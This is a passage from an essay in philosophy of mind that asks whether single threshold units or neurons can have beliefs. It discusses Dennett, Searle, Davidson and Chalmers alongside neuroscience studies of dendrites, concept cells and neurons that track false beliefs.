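Treating the unit as a rational fly-catcher improves on the dull prediction without requiring knowledge of the wiring. But the threshold formula is short, never fails in the idealized unit, and also predicts how the unit responds to pebbles and leaves. We have no such formula for people, so the intentional stance is often the only way to predict what they will do.

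That could make belief depend on how ignorant the observer is. Dennett considers Martians who can predict everything we do from physics and so don't need to treat us as believers. He replies that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger or vocal cord movements, all with the same effect on the market. A Martian who tracked only the particles wouldn't see what these movements have in common. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

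Dennett also asks what the thermostat's beliefs are about. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so he reduces its belief to the form "the A is too F", where A and F could stand for almost anything. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment.

Dennett then adds to the device step by step. It gets an eye that can recognize shivering occupants, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more ways to arise and more uses, and leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without being reorganized. Eventually its states could concern hardly anything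 except the heating of a room. Dennett thinks that at this point we say it has beliefs about heat and about this room, though he finds "no magic moment" at which they begin.

The prey unit is near the bottom of this scale. With equal weights and θ = 2, it fires when at least two of its three inputs are active. The same unit could compute the majority vote of three judges without any change to its weights. On Dennett's account, its firing has a thin meaning because it is connected to a frog's eye and tongue, much as the thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because it is attached to that boiler.

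The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test, which he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases. They belong together because in each one the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The prey unit fails too. At θ = 2, four patterns make it fire, but a single inequality covers all of them, so saying that the unit wants flies doesn't unite any cases that the physical explanation leaves separate.

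### Intrinsic intentionality

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) rejects McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. In his view, the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He also argues that McCarthy's claim would defeat its own purpose, because a science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and it can't do so if thermostats have minds too.

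According to Searle, we still say that a door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to describe them in terms that apply literally only to us. This kind of intentionality depends on an observer, whereas a person's belief has its content whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle calls the second kind intrinsic. If the difference between the mental and the nonmental depended on the observer, he says, an observer could treat people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental.

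Searle asks his readers to consider what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or hesitant. An all-or-none unit has no obvious way to believe something weakly. This is suggestive, but it isn't much of an argument against minimal beliefs, and Searle says he is asserting his position on thermostats without arguing for it. McCarthy later compared excluding simple cases like the thermostat from an account of belief to starting the number system at two.

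Searle's main argument, which concerns programs, is a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching Chinese symbols. His answers pass for a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. One reply is that a program could imitate the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answers by giving the man a system of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse, and instructions for turning the valves. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He concludes that the brain's power to cause intentional states is what matters, and that the sequence of firings is only the "formal shadow" of that power.

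McCulloch and Pitts's calculus describes this shadow. If Searle is right, nothing has intentional states just because the calculus's formulas are true of it. But his argument counts less clearly against the prey unit than against the thermostat. A frog's neuron has biological powers that a thermostat lacks, and Searle doesn't say how many neurons it takes to cause an intentional state, or which of their chemical properties matter.

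Searle later argued that even computation depends on an observer. As Preston explains the argument, computation is defined by syntax, and nothing in physics makes a state a piece of syntax, whereas a mental state has its content intrinsically. This fits the neuron that can equally be described as computing AND or OR. But if the unit's firing has a content intrinsically, Searle needs to explain what gives it that content instead of another.

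The usual way to resist Searle's contrast, as Nanay (2006) describes it, is to argue that a computer's intentionality doesn't derive from its programmer. Dennett instead argues that ours is derived too. In a 1987 essay, he imagines an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Someone moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is similar enough to trigger the same state. If the new owners chose the machine because it accepts their coin, that state now registers quarter-balboas, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. An American quarter would now trigger it by mistake. The prey unit would be in the same position if someone moved the animal to a pond stocked with edible pellets and bred its descendants there.

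Dennett thinks that people differ from the drinks machine only in how they got their purposes. Suppose a man freezes himself inside a robot built to keep him alive until the twenty-fifth century. Even if the robot came to plan and bargain cleverly, its goals would derive from his. Dennett argues that we are robots of this kind, which natural selection built to preserve genes.

The comparison is imperfect because the sleeper has real wants, while genes want things only in a manner of speaking, so it is odd to say that we borrow our intentionality from them. A defender of Dennett can drop the claim about borrowing and say only that selection gives our states their functions, as in teleosemantics. That explains how a state can have content without an interpreter, but it doesn't show that every such state is a belief.

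### How beliefs work together

According to common sense, beliefs combine with one another in reasoning and with desires to produce action, and people give up beliefs when the evidence counts against them.

In a 1978 article, the philosopher Stephen Stich used the first of these to separate beliefs from what he called subdoxastic states, which carry information and help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. In one of his examples, a speaker's brain stores a rule of grammar, *r*, and uses it to understand sentences. The speaker also believes that if *r* is correct, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule isn't available to her reasoning. If she came to *believe* that *r* is correct, she would probably draw the conclusion at once. Stich adds that people can usually become aware of their beliefs and report them,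 which they can't do with their stored rules of grammar.

The prey unit's firing seems to be subdoxastic at best. If it were a belief that there is a fly, an animal that had learned that flies gather near water should be able to use it to conclude that there is water nearby. But the signal goes only to the tongue. Connecting the prey unit to a "water" unit would let the animal make that one transition. A belief that there is a fly, however, can combine with indefinitely many others, including some that the believer acquires later, and a separate connection for each conclusion wouldn't provide this.

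The link with desire is easier to supply. Chalmers thinks it is plausibly part of the nature of belief and desire that people do what they believe will bring about what they desire. The earlier circuit follows a very simple version of this principle, since the tongue snaps only when both the prey unit and a hunger unit fire.

Without the hunger unit, though, nothing separates belief from desire. Suppose the unit's threshold drops from 3 to 2, so that the animal also snaps when only two detectors are active. On the earlier figures, with a fly present in 10% of moments, this is worthwhile if the animal is hungry enough that a fly is worth more than 25 wasted snaps. It is also worthwhile if a fly is worth only 10 wasted snaps but flies are now present in more than about 22% of moments. The lower threshold therefore suits an animal that wants flies more or one that expects more of them, and nothing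 in the unit shows which has changed.

Revising a belief takes more than responding to a new input. The unit stops firing when the fly leaves, but a person can also change her mind while things look the same to her. If a friend tells her that the fly on the cake is plastic, she stops believing it is a fly even though it still looks like one. An inhibitory input from a "plastic" detector would let the unit do something similar in that one case. But almost anything can turn out to be evidence about flies, and each unit has a fixed list of inputs. Training the unit on its mistakes changes what will make it fire in future, but doesn't lead it to revise a firing that has already occurred.

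Donald Davidson, whose Swampman appeared earlier, argued that no belief could exist without many others. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he discusses a dog that barks up an oak tree after a cat has run off. We say the dog thinks the cat went up the tree. Davidson asks what would make this a thought about a *tree* if the dog has no general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water, have leaves and burn. He doesn't think any fixed list of such beliefs is required, but he argues that without many of them we have no reason to say the belief is about a tree.

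Searle agrees with Davidson that an intentional state needs a network of others, a view that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality* describes as open to dispute but mainstream. The prey unit has no such network. It can't distinguish a fly from a pellet that activates the same detectors, and it lacks the further beliefs that would make its content *fly* and not *pellet*.

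Davidson's full position is stricter, requiring a believer to have the concept of belief, since it must understand that it could be mistaken. He held that having this concept requires language. On that view neither the frog nor the dog believes anything, so we learn little about threshold units in particular from the prey unit's failure. The milder requirement, that a believer have some network of beliefs, is more useful here because a dog could meet it and a single threshold unit could not. McCarthy would object to both requirements, because he ascribes mental qualities one at a time and refuses to answer the complaint that a machine has none unless it also does something else.

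### Whether part of an animal can believe

Another objection is that the unit is the wrong sort of thing to have beliefs, however elaborate its connections. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker make this objection in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They accuse many neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes), which is to ascribe to the brain, or to a part of it, something that makes sense only when said of the whole animal. They say a person's brain doesn't believe things, just as an aeroplane's engines don't fly.

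Bennett and Hacker's argument allows that parts can share the properties of wholes, as a green frog can have green legs. It depends on a point from Ludwig Wittgenstein about how we apply the word "believe". We say that someone believes there is a fly because of what she says and does, such as pointing, reaching for a newspaper or looking surprised when it turns out to be a raisin. A neuron can't do any of these things. They conclude that "the neuron believes there is a fly" has no clear sense, rather than being a false hypothesis that an experiment might have confirmed.

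Dennett replied that scientists who talk this way ascribe to parts of the brain something less than full belief, without the comprehension and responsibility that go with ordinary belief. He compares it to the way a small child "sort of" believes that her father is a doctor without quite knowing what a doctor is. Such talk is useful because it helps explain a clever system by dividing its work among less clever parts, and their work among still less clever ones. In Dennett's earlier account of this method, the division ends with parts so stupid that a machine can replace them, since they only have to remember whether to say yes or no when asked.

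That is a fair description of a threshold unit. It gives the unit a place in the explanation of how an animal believes things, but the explanation succeeds only because what happens at the lowest level no longer needs to be explained in terms of belief. If the prey unit had to believe that there was a fly, we would have to explain how it did so by dividing the work further among simpler parts inside it.

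Bennett and Hacker can allow scientists to give "believe" a new meaning as long as the scientists don't keep drawing the old conclusions from it, which seems a reasonable condition. From "the animal believes there is a fly", we can infer that the animal will probably do something else about the fly if its tongue is stuck, but from "the unit sort of believes there is a fly", we can infer only that the unit is sending its signal. The second phrase does little harm as long as nobody infers more than that.

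### Sixteen propositions in one network

If single units are too simple to have beliefs, one might still hope to find beliefs *in* units, with one unit or connection in a believer's brain for each thing believed. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some networks store propositions without containing anything of this kind. (This is the same Ramsey who compares receptors to relays.)

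Their network had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. Eight of the inputs coded a subject, such as "dogs", and the other eight a predicate, such as "have fur". Training on sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish changed the weights in small steps until the output was close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The units had graded outputs, so they weren't strictly threshold units, but each still responded to a weighted sum of its inputs.

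A single threshold unit cannot accept "dogs have legs" and "fish have fins" while rejecting "dogs have fins" and "fish have legs". Let d, f, l and n be what the inputs for "dogs", "fish", "have legs" and "have fins" add to its sum, and let θ be its threshold. Accepting the true sentences requires d + l ≥ θ and f + n ≥ θ, so d + f + l + n ≥ 2θ. Rejecting the false ones requires d + n < θ and f + l < θ, so d + f + l + n < 2θ, contradicting the first result. A single unit cannot compute "exactly one" for the same reason. The middle units overcome this limit, but they also spread what the network has learned over many connections.

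None of the network's 68 connections between units was the belief that dogs have fur. Each connection from an input unit helped determine the answer to every sentence that activated that input, and the four middle units took part in every answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a second network on the same sixteen sentences plus one more, "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's throughout. Both networks stored "dogs have fur", but the researchers found no shared weight or group of weights that stored it.

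Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought that storing all beliefs in the same weights conflicted with how we ordinarily explain what people do. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the weekend at a hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying, and we would ordinarily think he might have used only one of them. But if all his beliefs lie in the same weights, and all the weights contribute to each conclusion, it seems to make no sense to ask which one he used. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that *if* human memory works like their networks, beliefs do not exist.

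The philosopher Andy Clark replied that they were looking for beliefs at the wrong level. Networks with quite different weights can produce similar patterns of activity in their middle units, for example in response to sentences about furry animals, so one description of these patterns can apply to both networks even if their weights have nothing in common. This answers the complaint that the networks share nothing, but we can't tell from similar patterns alone which belief Clouseau used.

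Chalmers suggests that a neural network's standing beliefs would be in its weights, while its judgments at a particular moment would be in its activity. Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train could then share the same weights, even if only the thought of the hotel became active while he listened to the butler. The small networks can't show this difference, because they answer one sentence at a time and don't draw conclusions from their answers.

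Dennett can accept the networks as they are. He distinguishes the pattern in a person's behavior, which we describe in terms of beliefs, from a matching pattern of separate states in the brain. He thinks there are reasons to expect the pattern in the brain, but that someone can doubt it without doubting the pattern in behavior. On his view, a system could believe sixteen things without each belief being a separable part of it.

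What the trained prey unit learned is stored in its weights, which ended up as 0, 0 and 2. These weights only make the unit fire when something moves. They can't help the animal infer that a motionless thing isn't food, or wonder why leaves taste bad. This is a reason not to read them as a standing belief that whatever moves is food.

### Generalized propositional attitudes

Chalmers hopes his category of generalized propositional attitudes will keep the usefulness of belief and desire while avoiding the argument about who really has them. The category covers a thermostat's goal and its representation of the temperature, and it allows attitudes other than the familiar ones.

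He thinks there are several notions similar to belief, and that disputes over which of them is *really* belief are at least partly verbal. This seems right about part of the dispute between McCarthy and Searle, since they agree about what a thermostat does, and McCarthy never suggests that it can be anxious or dogmatic. But they also disagree about whether a mental state's content is a fact about the system independent of anyone's interpretation, and they couldn't resolve that by changing their terminology.

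The wider category lets us compare very different systems. Thermostats with different mechanisms can have the same representation and the same goal, and so can an animal and a machine. Chalmers accepts that a mechanistic explanation will often predict behaviour better than one in terms of attitudes. He thinks the latter can still be easier to understand, give a system's reasons for what it did, and capture generalizations that a mechanistic one misses.

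We learn much less from being told that something has a generalized attitude than from being told that it has a belief. If a person believes the room is cold, we can expect her to look for a jumper, say it's cold if someone asks, and be surprised if the thermometer reads 30 degrees. If a thermostat has a generalized attitude with the same content, we can expect only that it will turn on the heat. Anyone who uses the wider term therefore has to add what the state can do, such as whether it can enter into inferences or serve more than one goal. Searle's complaint also remains, since we can't explain what is distinctive about minds with a category that includes thermostats. Chalmers treats that as a separate question, and he admits that defining exactly when something has a generalized attitude will take work.

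Even this category fits the thermostat better than it fits the prey unit. The thermostat's reading and setting can change independently, which is a reason to compare the reading to a belief and the setting to a goal. The prey unit has a single signal, which varies with the detectors and drives the tongue. The circuit gets a separate goal-like state only when something like the hunger unit is added, and the two attitudes then belong more naturally to the circuit than to either unit.

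## What recordings from single neurons in brains show

The prey unit and the frog are invented, so two questions about real neurons bear on the example. Do they compute anything like a threshold formula, and does the firing of a single neuron ever matter to an animal the way the prey unit's firing matters to the frog?

### Dendrites that prefer one input to two

A neuron receives most of its inputs on its dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to the cell body. In the threshold formula, dendrites only add up their inputs. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, examined slices of living cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They put one electrode in a cell's body and another in its main dendrite, passed current into the dendrite, and found a calcium-dependent spike that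 starts there.

Ordinary spikes are all-or-none, but these dendritic spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them, and they shrank as it rose. On the researchers' fitted curve, a current twice the threshold produces a spike about 8% of full size. In one cell, injecting 260 or 275 picoamperes into the dendrite made the cell body fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not. A threshold unit can't respond this way, because increasing an input with a positive weight never stops it from firing.

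The dendrite can compute "exactly one of two" if each of two groups of inputs is strong enough to trigger the dendritic spike but the two together are too strong. Gidon and colleagues showed this in a computer model of the cell with 25 synapses in each group, not with real synapses. In the model, the dendrite computes "exactly one" while the cell body computes "or", so the cell resembles a small network of units. The dendrite's result may not reach distant cells, because a cell signals them with the cell body's spike, and in 20 of the 37 cells the dendritic spikes never made the cell body fire.

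Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, found conditions under which a simulated cell's output does follow the dendrite. Either group of inputs alone made the cell body fire, but both together silenced it. The cell responded this way when the synapses were active at scattered random times, but not when all the synapses in a group were active at once. It is unknown whether living brains meet this condition. Matthew Larkum, one of Gidon's co-authors, says in an article on ECN Berlin's website that information is missing about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

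### How far a threshold-like formula predicts real neurons

The physicist Christopher Lynn started from recordings of whole populations. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, which *Nature Physics* published in 2026 under a different title, asks how much of a neuron's activity one can predict from its relation to each input taken singly. The least committal model that matches those relations is

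probability of firing = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is a threshold unit with a soft edge. As the probabilities approach 0 and 1, it becomes an ordinary threshold unit with θ = −b. "Exactly one of two" defeats it completely. If each input is independently active half the time, learning the state of one still leaves the output at 50%.

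Lynn applied the model to recordings in which active neurons glow, and counted each neuron as active or silent in each time window. For each neuron, an algorithm picked the other neurons that best predicted its activity, and stopped when the model also accounted for the neuron's correlations with the neurons not picked.

| Recording | Neurons recorded | Inputs the typical neuron needed | Variability explained |
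|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus, on a virtual track | 1,485 | 214 | Over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, viewing natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Roundworm, moving freely | 128 | 5 | 62% |

The models also predicted 99.85% of the three-way correlations that Lynn checked in the hippocampus, although he had not fitted the models to any such correlations. According to Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026), he had expected simple dependencies, interactions between inputs, and noise to contribute roughly equally.

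The study shows that a formula like the threshold unit's predicts most of these neurons well, but it doesn't show that they work by adding up signals from their synapses. The "inputs" are good predictors, not known synaptic connections, and Lynn points out that a weight may reflect some third thing that drives both cells. The time windows lasted a thirtieth of a second in the hippocampus and two thirds of a second in the visual cortex, long enough for influence to run in either direction.

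Lynn's result also conflicts little with the findings on human dendrites, because Lynn's data come from mice and worms, and the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* notes that the matching cells in rats lack the unusual current. A neuron could also compute "exactly one" and still look like a threshold unit. If two inputs are independent and each is active 5% of the time, both are active only 0.25% of the time, and an "or" unit correctly predicts the output of an "exactly one" cell the rest of the time. Lynn's test of three-way correlations can detect such a cell only if the inputs are active together often enough to affect the result.

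The threshold unit therefore seems a fair first description of many neurons, but its computational limits are a poor guide to those of a single human neuron.

### Barlow's doctrine

*Single Units and Sensation* (1972), by the physiologist Horace Barlow, is the best-known statement of the idea that single cells stand for meaningful things. He proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons. On his view, each of these neurons stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolizes, and faster firing corresponds to greater certainty that the pattern is present.

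Barlow compares a neuron to a word, which is a weaker claim than McCulloch's that every neuron in the brain expresses a proposition. But Barlow also links firing rate to certainty, and certainty is always certainty *that* something is so. A cell that stood for flies would therefore signal something like a proposition, namely that there was a fly, with more or less confidence.

Showing that a neuron represents a proposition takes several kinds of evidence. A cell that fires for flies and little else is selective, and its firing carries information. To show that the animal uses the firing, researchers have to relate it to the animal's behavior, preferably by interfering with the cell. To show that the firing has propositional content, they also need a reason to call some of the firings false.

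### A monkey's judgement of motion

In *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, Kenneth Britten and colleagues (1992) compared the responses of single cells in monkeys with the same monkeys' judgements. A monkey watched moving dots for two seconds. Some of the dots moved together in one direction while the rest moved at random, and the monkey reported which of two opposite directions it had seen. As it watched, the researchers recorded from a cell in area MT, a part of the visual cortex where most cells respond best to one direction of motion. They matched the position, speed and direction of the dots to that cell's preferences.

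The researchers then measured what fraction of the dots had to move together for the monkey to be right 82% of the time, and what fraction an observer who saw only the cell's spikes would need to do as well. For most cells the two fractions were very similar, and for some the observer would need a smaller fraction than the monkey did.

Single cells can be as sensitive to motion as the whole animal, but one cell's response doesn't by itself give a decision about the direction of motion. To derive a decision, Britten and colleagues compared the cell's spike count with its counts from trials of opposite motion, treating those as the responses of a second cell with the opposite preference. They counted spikes over two seconds, so any one spike made little difference.

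The evidence that the monkey uses a particular cell is weaker. In a 1996 follow-up, the same group tried to guess the monkey's choice from one cell's spikes on trials with identical motion. They were right about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. This fits with each cell contributing a little to a large pool, but cells that merely vary along with the pool would give the same figure.

Even so, of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a false signal. On some trials, no dots moved together. If a cell that prefers rightward motion happened to fire fast on such a trial and the monkey reported rightward motion, we would naturally say that both were wrong. The content of the cell's signal would be something like "rightward motion here now", which has a truth condition without needing a subject. The case would be stronger if we knew that the monkey's choice depended on those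 cells.

### Stimulating one cell in a rat

In *Behavioural Report of Single Neuron Stimulation in Somatosensory Cortex*, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht (2008) trained rats to lick when a weak current excited the whisker area of the cortex. They then placed a fine glass electrode against one cell and made that cell alone fire a short burst of spikes. The rats responded more often than on trials without stimulation, and on average the burst produced a response in about 5% of trials. The effect varied greatly from cell to cell, and was weak for cells that excite others but stronger and more variable for cells that inhibit them.

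This is the clearest evidence that one neuron can affect what an animal does, and the rat even responds with its tongue. But every firing of the prey unit produces a snap, while the rat's cell is more like one prey unit among many, whose firing usually changes nothing.

Before the experiment, the cell presumably responded to some movement of the whiskers, but nothing in the result suggests that the rats felt a whisker move during the burst. They had learned to respond to an electrical disturbance. On Millikan's approach, the meaning of the burst depends on what had to be true for licking to succeed during training, which is that a reward was available. A burst could then be false if the rat licked and got nothing. But this content comes from the training and would be the same for any cell whose burst the rat could detect. The experiment supports use but provides very little evidence for Barlow's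 idea that each cell has a meaning of its own.

### Cells that respond to one person

The most famous candidates for such cells were recorded in people. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in patients with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, which lets researchers record from cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is essential for memory. For *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units in eight patients. A unit is a separable electrical signal, which may come from one cell or from a few neighbours. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to quite different pictures of the same person, place or object.

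One unit responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, to a drawing of her, and to her written name. A written name looks nothing like a face, so this unit can't simply be detecting a shape.

Such cells are now called "concept cells", and later work has made them look more reliable but less like sentences. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) had nine patients learn and retell short stories. Each person appeared in two stories. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and sees Jackie Chan, who says he likes the narrator's shirt. Of 737 units, 33 responded to one of the people or places in the stories, and only one of those 33 responded differently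 to the two stories about its preferred person. None of the other 704 responded differently to the stories while the patients were learning them. Using all the units in a session together, a decoding program identified the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The two stories differ in what happened, where and when, which takes a sentence to express. The activity that Rey and colleagues recorded carries the name but not these details. Other cells, or timing across many cells, may well carry them, because the patients did learn the stories.

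The retelling provides a second reason to doubt that these firings are sentences. Of the 22 responsive units that Rey and colleagues could follow into this phase, 16 still fired more for their person than for others, and their activity rose before the patient said the name, with no picture of that person on the screen. One of the units responded to Diego Topa, an Argentinian television presenter. If its firing meant "Diego Topa is here now", it would be false whenever the patient remembered him. It is much more natural to say that the firing helps the patient think *of* Topa, whatever the patient then thinks about him. Millikan's argument that a signal gets its truth condition from its time and place works for a hen's food call, but it seems not to work for a cell that fires in memory as well as in perception.

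### Objections to concept cells

Researchers can show a patient only a limited number of pictures, so a cell that responds to many things can appear to respond to only one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cell responds to 100 of the 20,000 people and things a patient knows, and that the researchers show pictures of 100 of the 20,000, chosen at random. The cell will respond to none of the pictures about 61% of the time, to exactly one 30% of the time, and to two or more 9% of the time. Among such cells that respond to at least one picture, more than three quarters will therefore respond to only one.

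Researchers can also fail to recognize a concept cell. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the written name. It notes that any of the units that stayed silent might have been a concept cell for something the researchers didn't show.

Some cells respond to more than one person. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe one that fired for the actor Mr. T, in photographs and in writing, and for Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. This cell is a real example of the disjunction problem, because its firing, judged by its correlations, means "Mr. T or Dolph Lundgren". Arruda and Quian Quiroga think that the cell belongs to two overlapping groups,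 one for each man, and that the brain stores associations through such overlap. A cell for one person may start to respond to another after the patient meets both at the same event. But an association is not a proposition either, since the overlap would be the same whichever man beat the other.

Researchers also dispute whether the cells respond to concepts at all. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, showed 14 patients 500 photographs of objects from 50 categories. They used activity in the visual areas of the patients' temporal lobes to construct a space in which objects with similar features lie close together. Cells in the medial temporal lobe responded to objects from particular regions of this space. A cell that seems to stand for a concept might therefore be responding to any object that falls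 in its region.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject an earlier study that interpreted cells in this way. They argue that many of the responses it reported could be due to chance, because it showed each picture only once and set a low standard for a response. The cells that preferred a single person also took 438 milliseconds to respond, which they consider too slow for visual perception. Facial features may also correlate with what viewers know about the people pictured, so a match with visual features doesn't rule out a conceptual explanation. The criticisms of method don't necessarily apply to the 2026 work, which allows for conceptual as well as visual similarity within its regions. Responses to written names remain the best evidence against a purely visual account, but only 27% of the selective units in the sleep study had them.

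Finally, no concept has just one cell that responds to it. Researchers sample a tiny part of the region and still find cells that respond to a particular actress, which would be very unlikely if there were only a few. Lynn's models suggest similar redundancy in mice, since a typical neuron could lose nearly 90% of its inputs before the rest stopped predicting its activity. Defenders can reply that a cell can still have a content that other cells share, just as a notice means the same thing however many copies people put up. That seems right about selectivity, but the redundancy makes it much less likely that the person's thoughts or actions depend on any particular cell.

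### Cells that track another person's false belief

In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) studied cells that seem to deal with propositions directly. Their participants were awake while surgeons implanted electrodes to treat conditions such as tremor and Parkinson's disease. Each heard a short story and then a question. In one story, you and Tom see a jar on the table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to the cupboard. The question is where Tom thinks the jar is. In a matching story that involves no beliefs, you photograph the jar before moving it, and the question is where the jar is in the picture.

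The researchers recorded 212 cells in the frontal lobes of 11 people. They found 42 that distinguished questions about beliefs from questions about physical things, and 49 that distinguished Tom's false beliefs from his true ones. They also measured how well a decoder could classify trials from such cells, where guessing would give 50%:

| What the decoder had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
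| Another person's belief and a physical fact | 83% |
| Another person's false belief and a true one | 78% |
| An outdated physical record and an accurate one, from the cells for others' beliefs | 50% |
| The participant's own belief, imagined as false or as true, from cells of the same kind | 49% |

The last two results rule out the simpler explanations that the cells were responding to any mismatch between past and present, or to falsity in general. In a further control, Tom watches through the window as you move the jar, so his belief about it is true. The decoder distinguished this case from the one in which he doesn't know the jar has moved, with 77% accuracy.

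In the experiment, a cell that distinguishes false beliefs from true ones does so both for Tom's belief about the jar and for Sallie's about the apple in her shoebox. Its firing corresponds at most to "that belief is false", and something else has to determine which belief that is. The experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a single cell can represent the proposition that Tom thinks the jar is on the table. Predicting four features of a trial together, including whether the belief was false and what sort of item it concerned, took a population of cells, and even then the decoder was right 36% of the time, against 6% by chance. Jamali told Medical Xpress (*Scientists identify individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans*, 2021) that each neuron encodes different bits of information, and that the detailed content comes from combining them.

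The firing rates support the same conclusion. In one comparison, the cells averaged about 1.5 spikes a second, and a question lasted about two seconds. A decoder might receive three spikes from a cell on one trial and four on another, which is very different from receiving a pulse that signals something.

There is some evidence that the participants used this activity. The decoder distinguished false from true beliefs 72% of the time when they answered correctly, but only 56% when they answered wrongly. The drop could mean that people go wrong when the signal is poor. On those trials, the signal seems to have faded rather than misrepresented Tom's belief. If the cells had regularly signalled a true belief when his was false, and the participant had answered accordingly, the decoder should have been wrong more often than right.

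### Who reads the code

In all these studies, an experimenter with a list of the stimuli interprets the firing. The neuroscientist Romain Brette bases a general criticism of the coding metaphor on this in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018, in a journal volume dated 2019). He argues that a cell's tuning depends on details of the experiment that its spikes don't convey. For example, Britten's group fixed the speed and position of the dots to suit each cell. Outside the laboratory, the same spike count could come from slow motion in the cell's preferred direction or fast motion in another, and the rest of the brain receives only the spikes.

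Brette adds that a code conveys something only to a reader who already knows what its symbols stand for. The experimenter knows because she chose the pictures, but the brain has no independent access to the pictures to check its spikes against. He also thinks it misleading to treat spikes as symbols to be read, since they are events that act on other cells in circuits with feedback loops. Codes of this kind also have no structure, so they can't represent how things are related.

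The findings on concept cells partly answer the point about context. The cells' responses hardly changed whether the person was looking at a picture or learning a story, and for most cells they hardly changed when the person retold the story. But Rey and colleagues varied the context only within a simple memory task, and they contrast their result with many studies in which the responses of hippocampal cells in rats and monkeys change with the surroundings or the task. Dependence on context also doesn't rule out a content, since context can help determine what the content is, as it does for "It is raining".

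Brette's point about the reader is harder to answer if content is only correlation. It has less force against theories that explain content by how a receiver uses a signal, since on those theories an experimenter's ability to decode the signal doesn't give it content. A receiver doesn't need a list of meanings. Houweling and Brecht's rats had none, but training had changed what they did when the cells fired. Applying such theories requires evidence about what the rest of the brain does with the signal, and this evidence is scarce for human cells. The decoders in the studies by Rey's and Jamali's groups learned from trials that the researchers had labelled, and nobody has shown that any group of neurons performs the same calculation.

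The recordings seem to support Brette on structure, at least for individual cells. Some cells respond to a person whatever that person is doing, and others respond to the falsity of someone else's belief whatever the belief is about. Jamali and colleagues only recorded from cells, but a direct test of use would be to stimulate a few such cells while a patient answers a question and see whether the answer changes from the cupboard to the table.

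## What single units in artificial neural networks show

Stimulating cells while a patient answers questions requires surgery, but researchers can run the same kind of experiment on an artificial neural network with a laptop. They can read every unit's activity, change one unit or many, and rerun the same input to see whether the answer changes.

Chalmers compares this with a thought experiment by David Lewis, in which we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes and desires. Nobody knows that much about a real person, but researchers come close with a network, since they know its weights, its activity and how it was trained. If they still disagree about what a unit represents, more measurements may not settle the question.

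Units in these networks usually have graded outputs. A common type adds up its weighted inputs as a threshold unit does, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

### A unit as a set of situations

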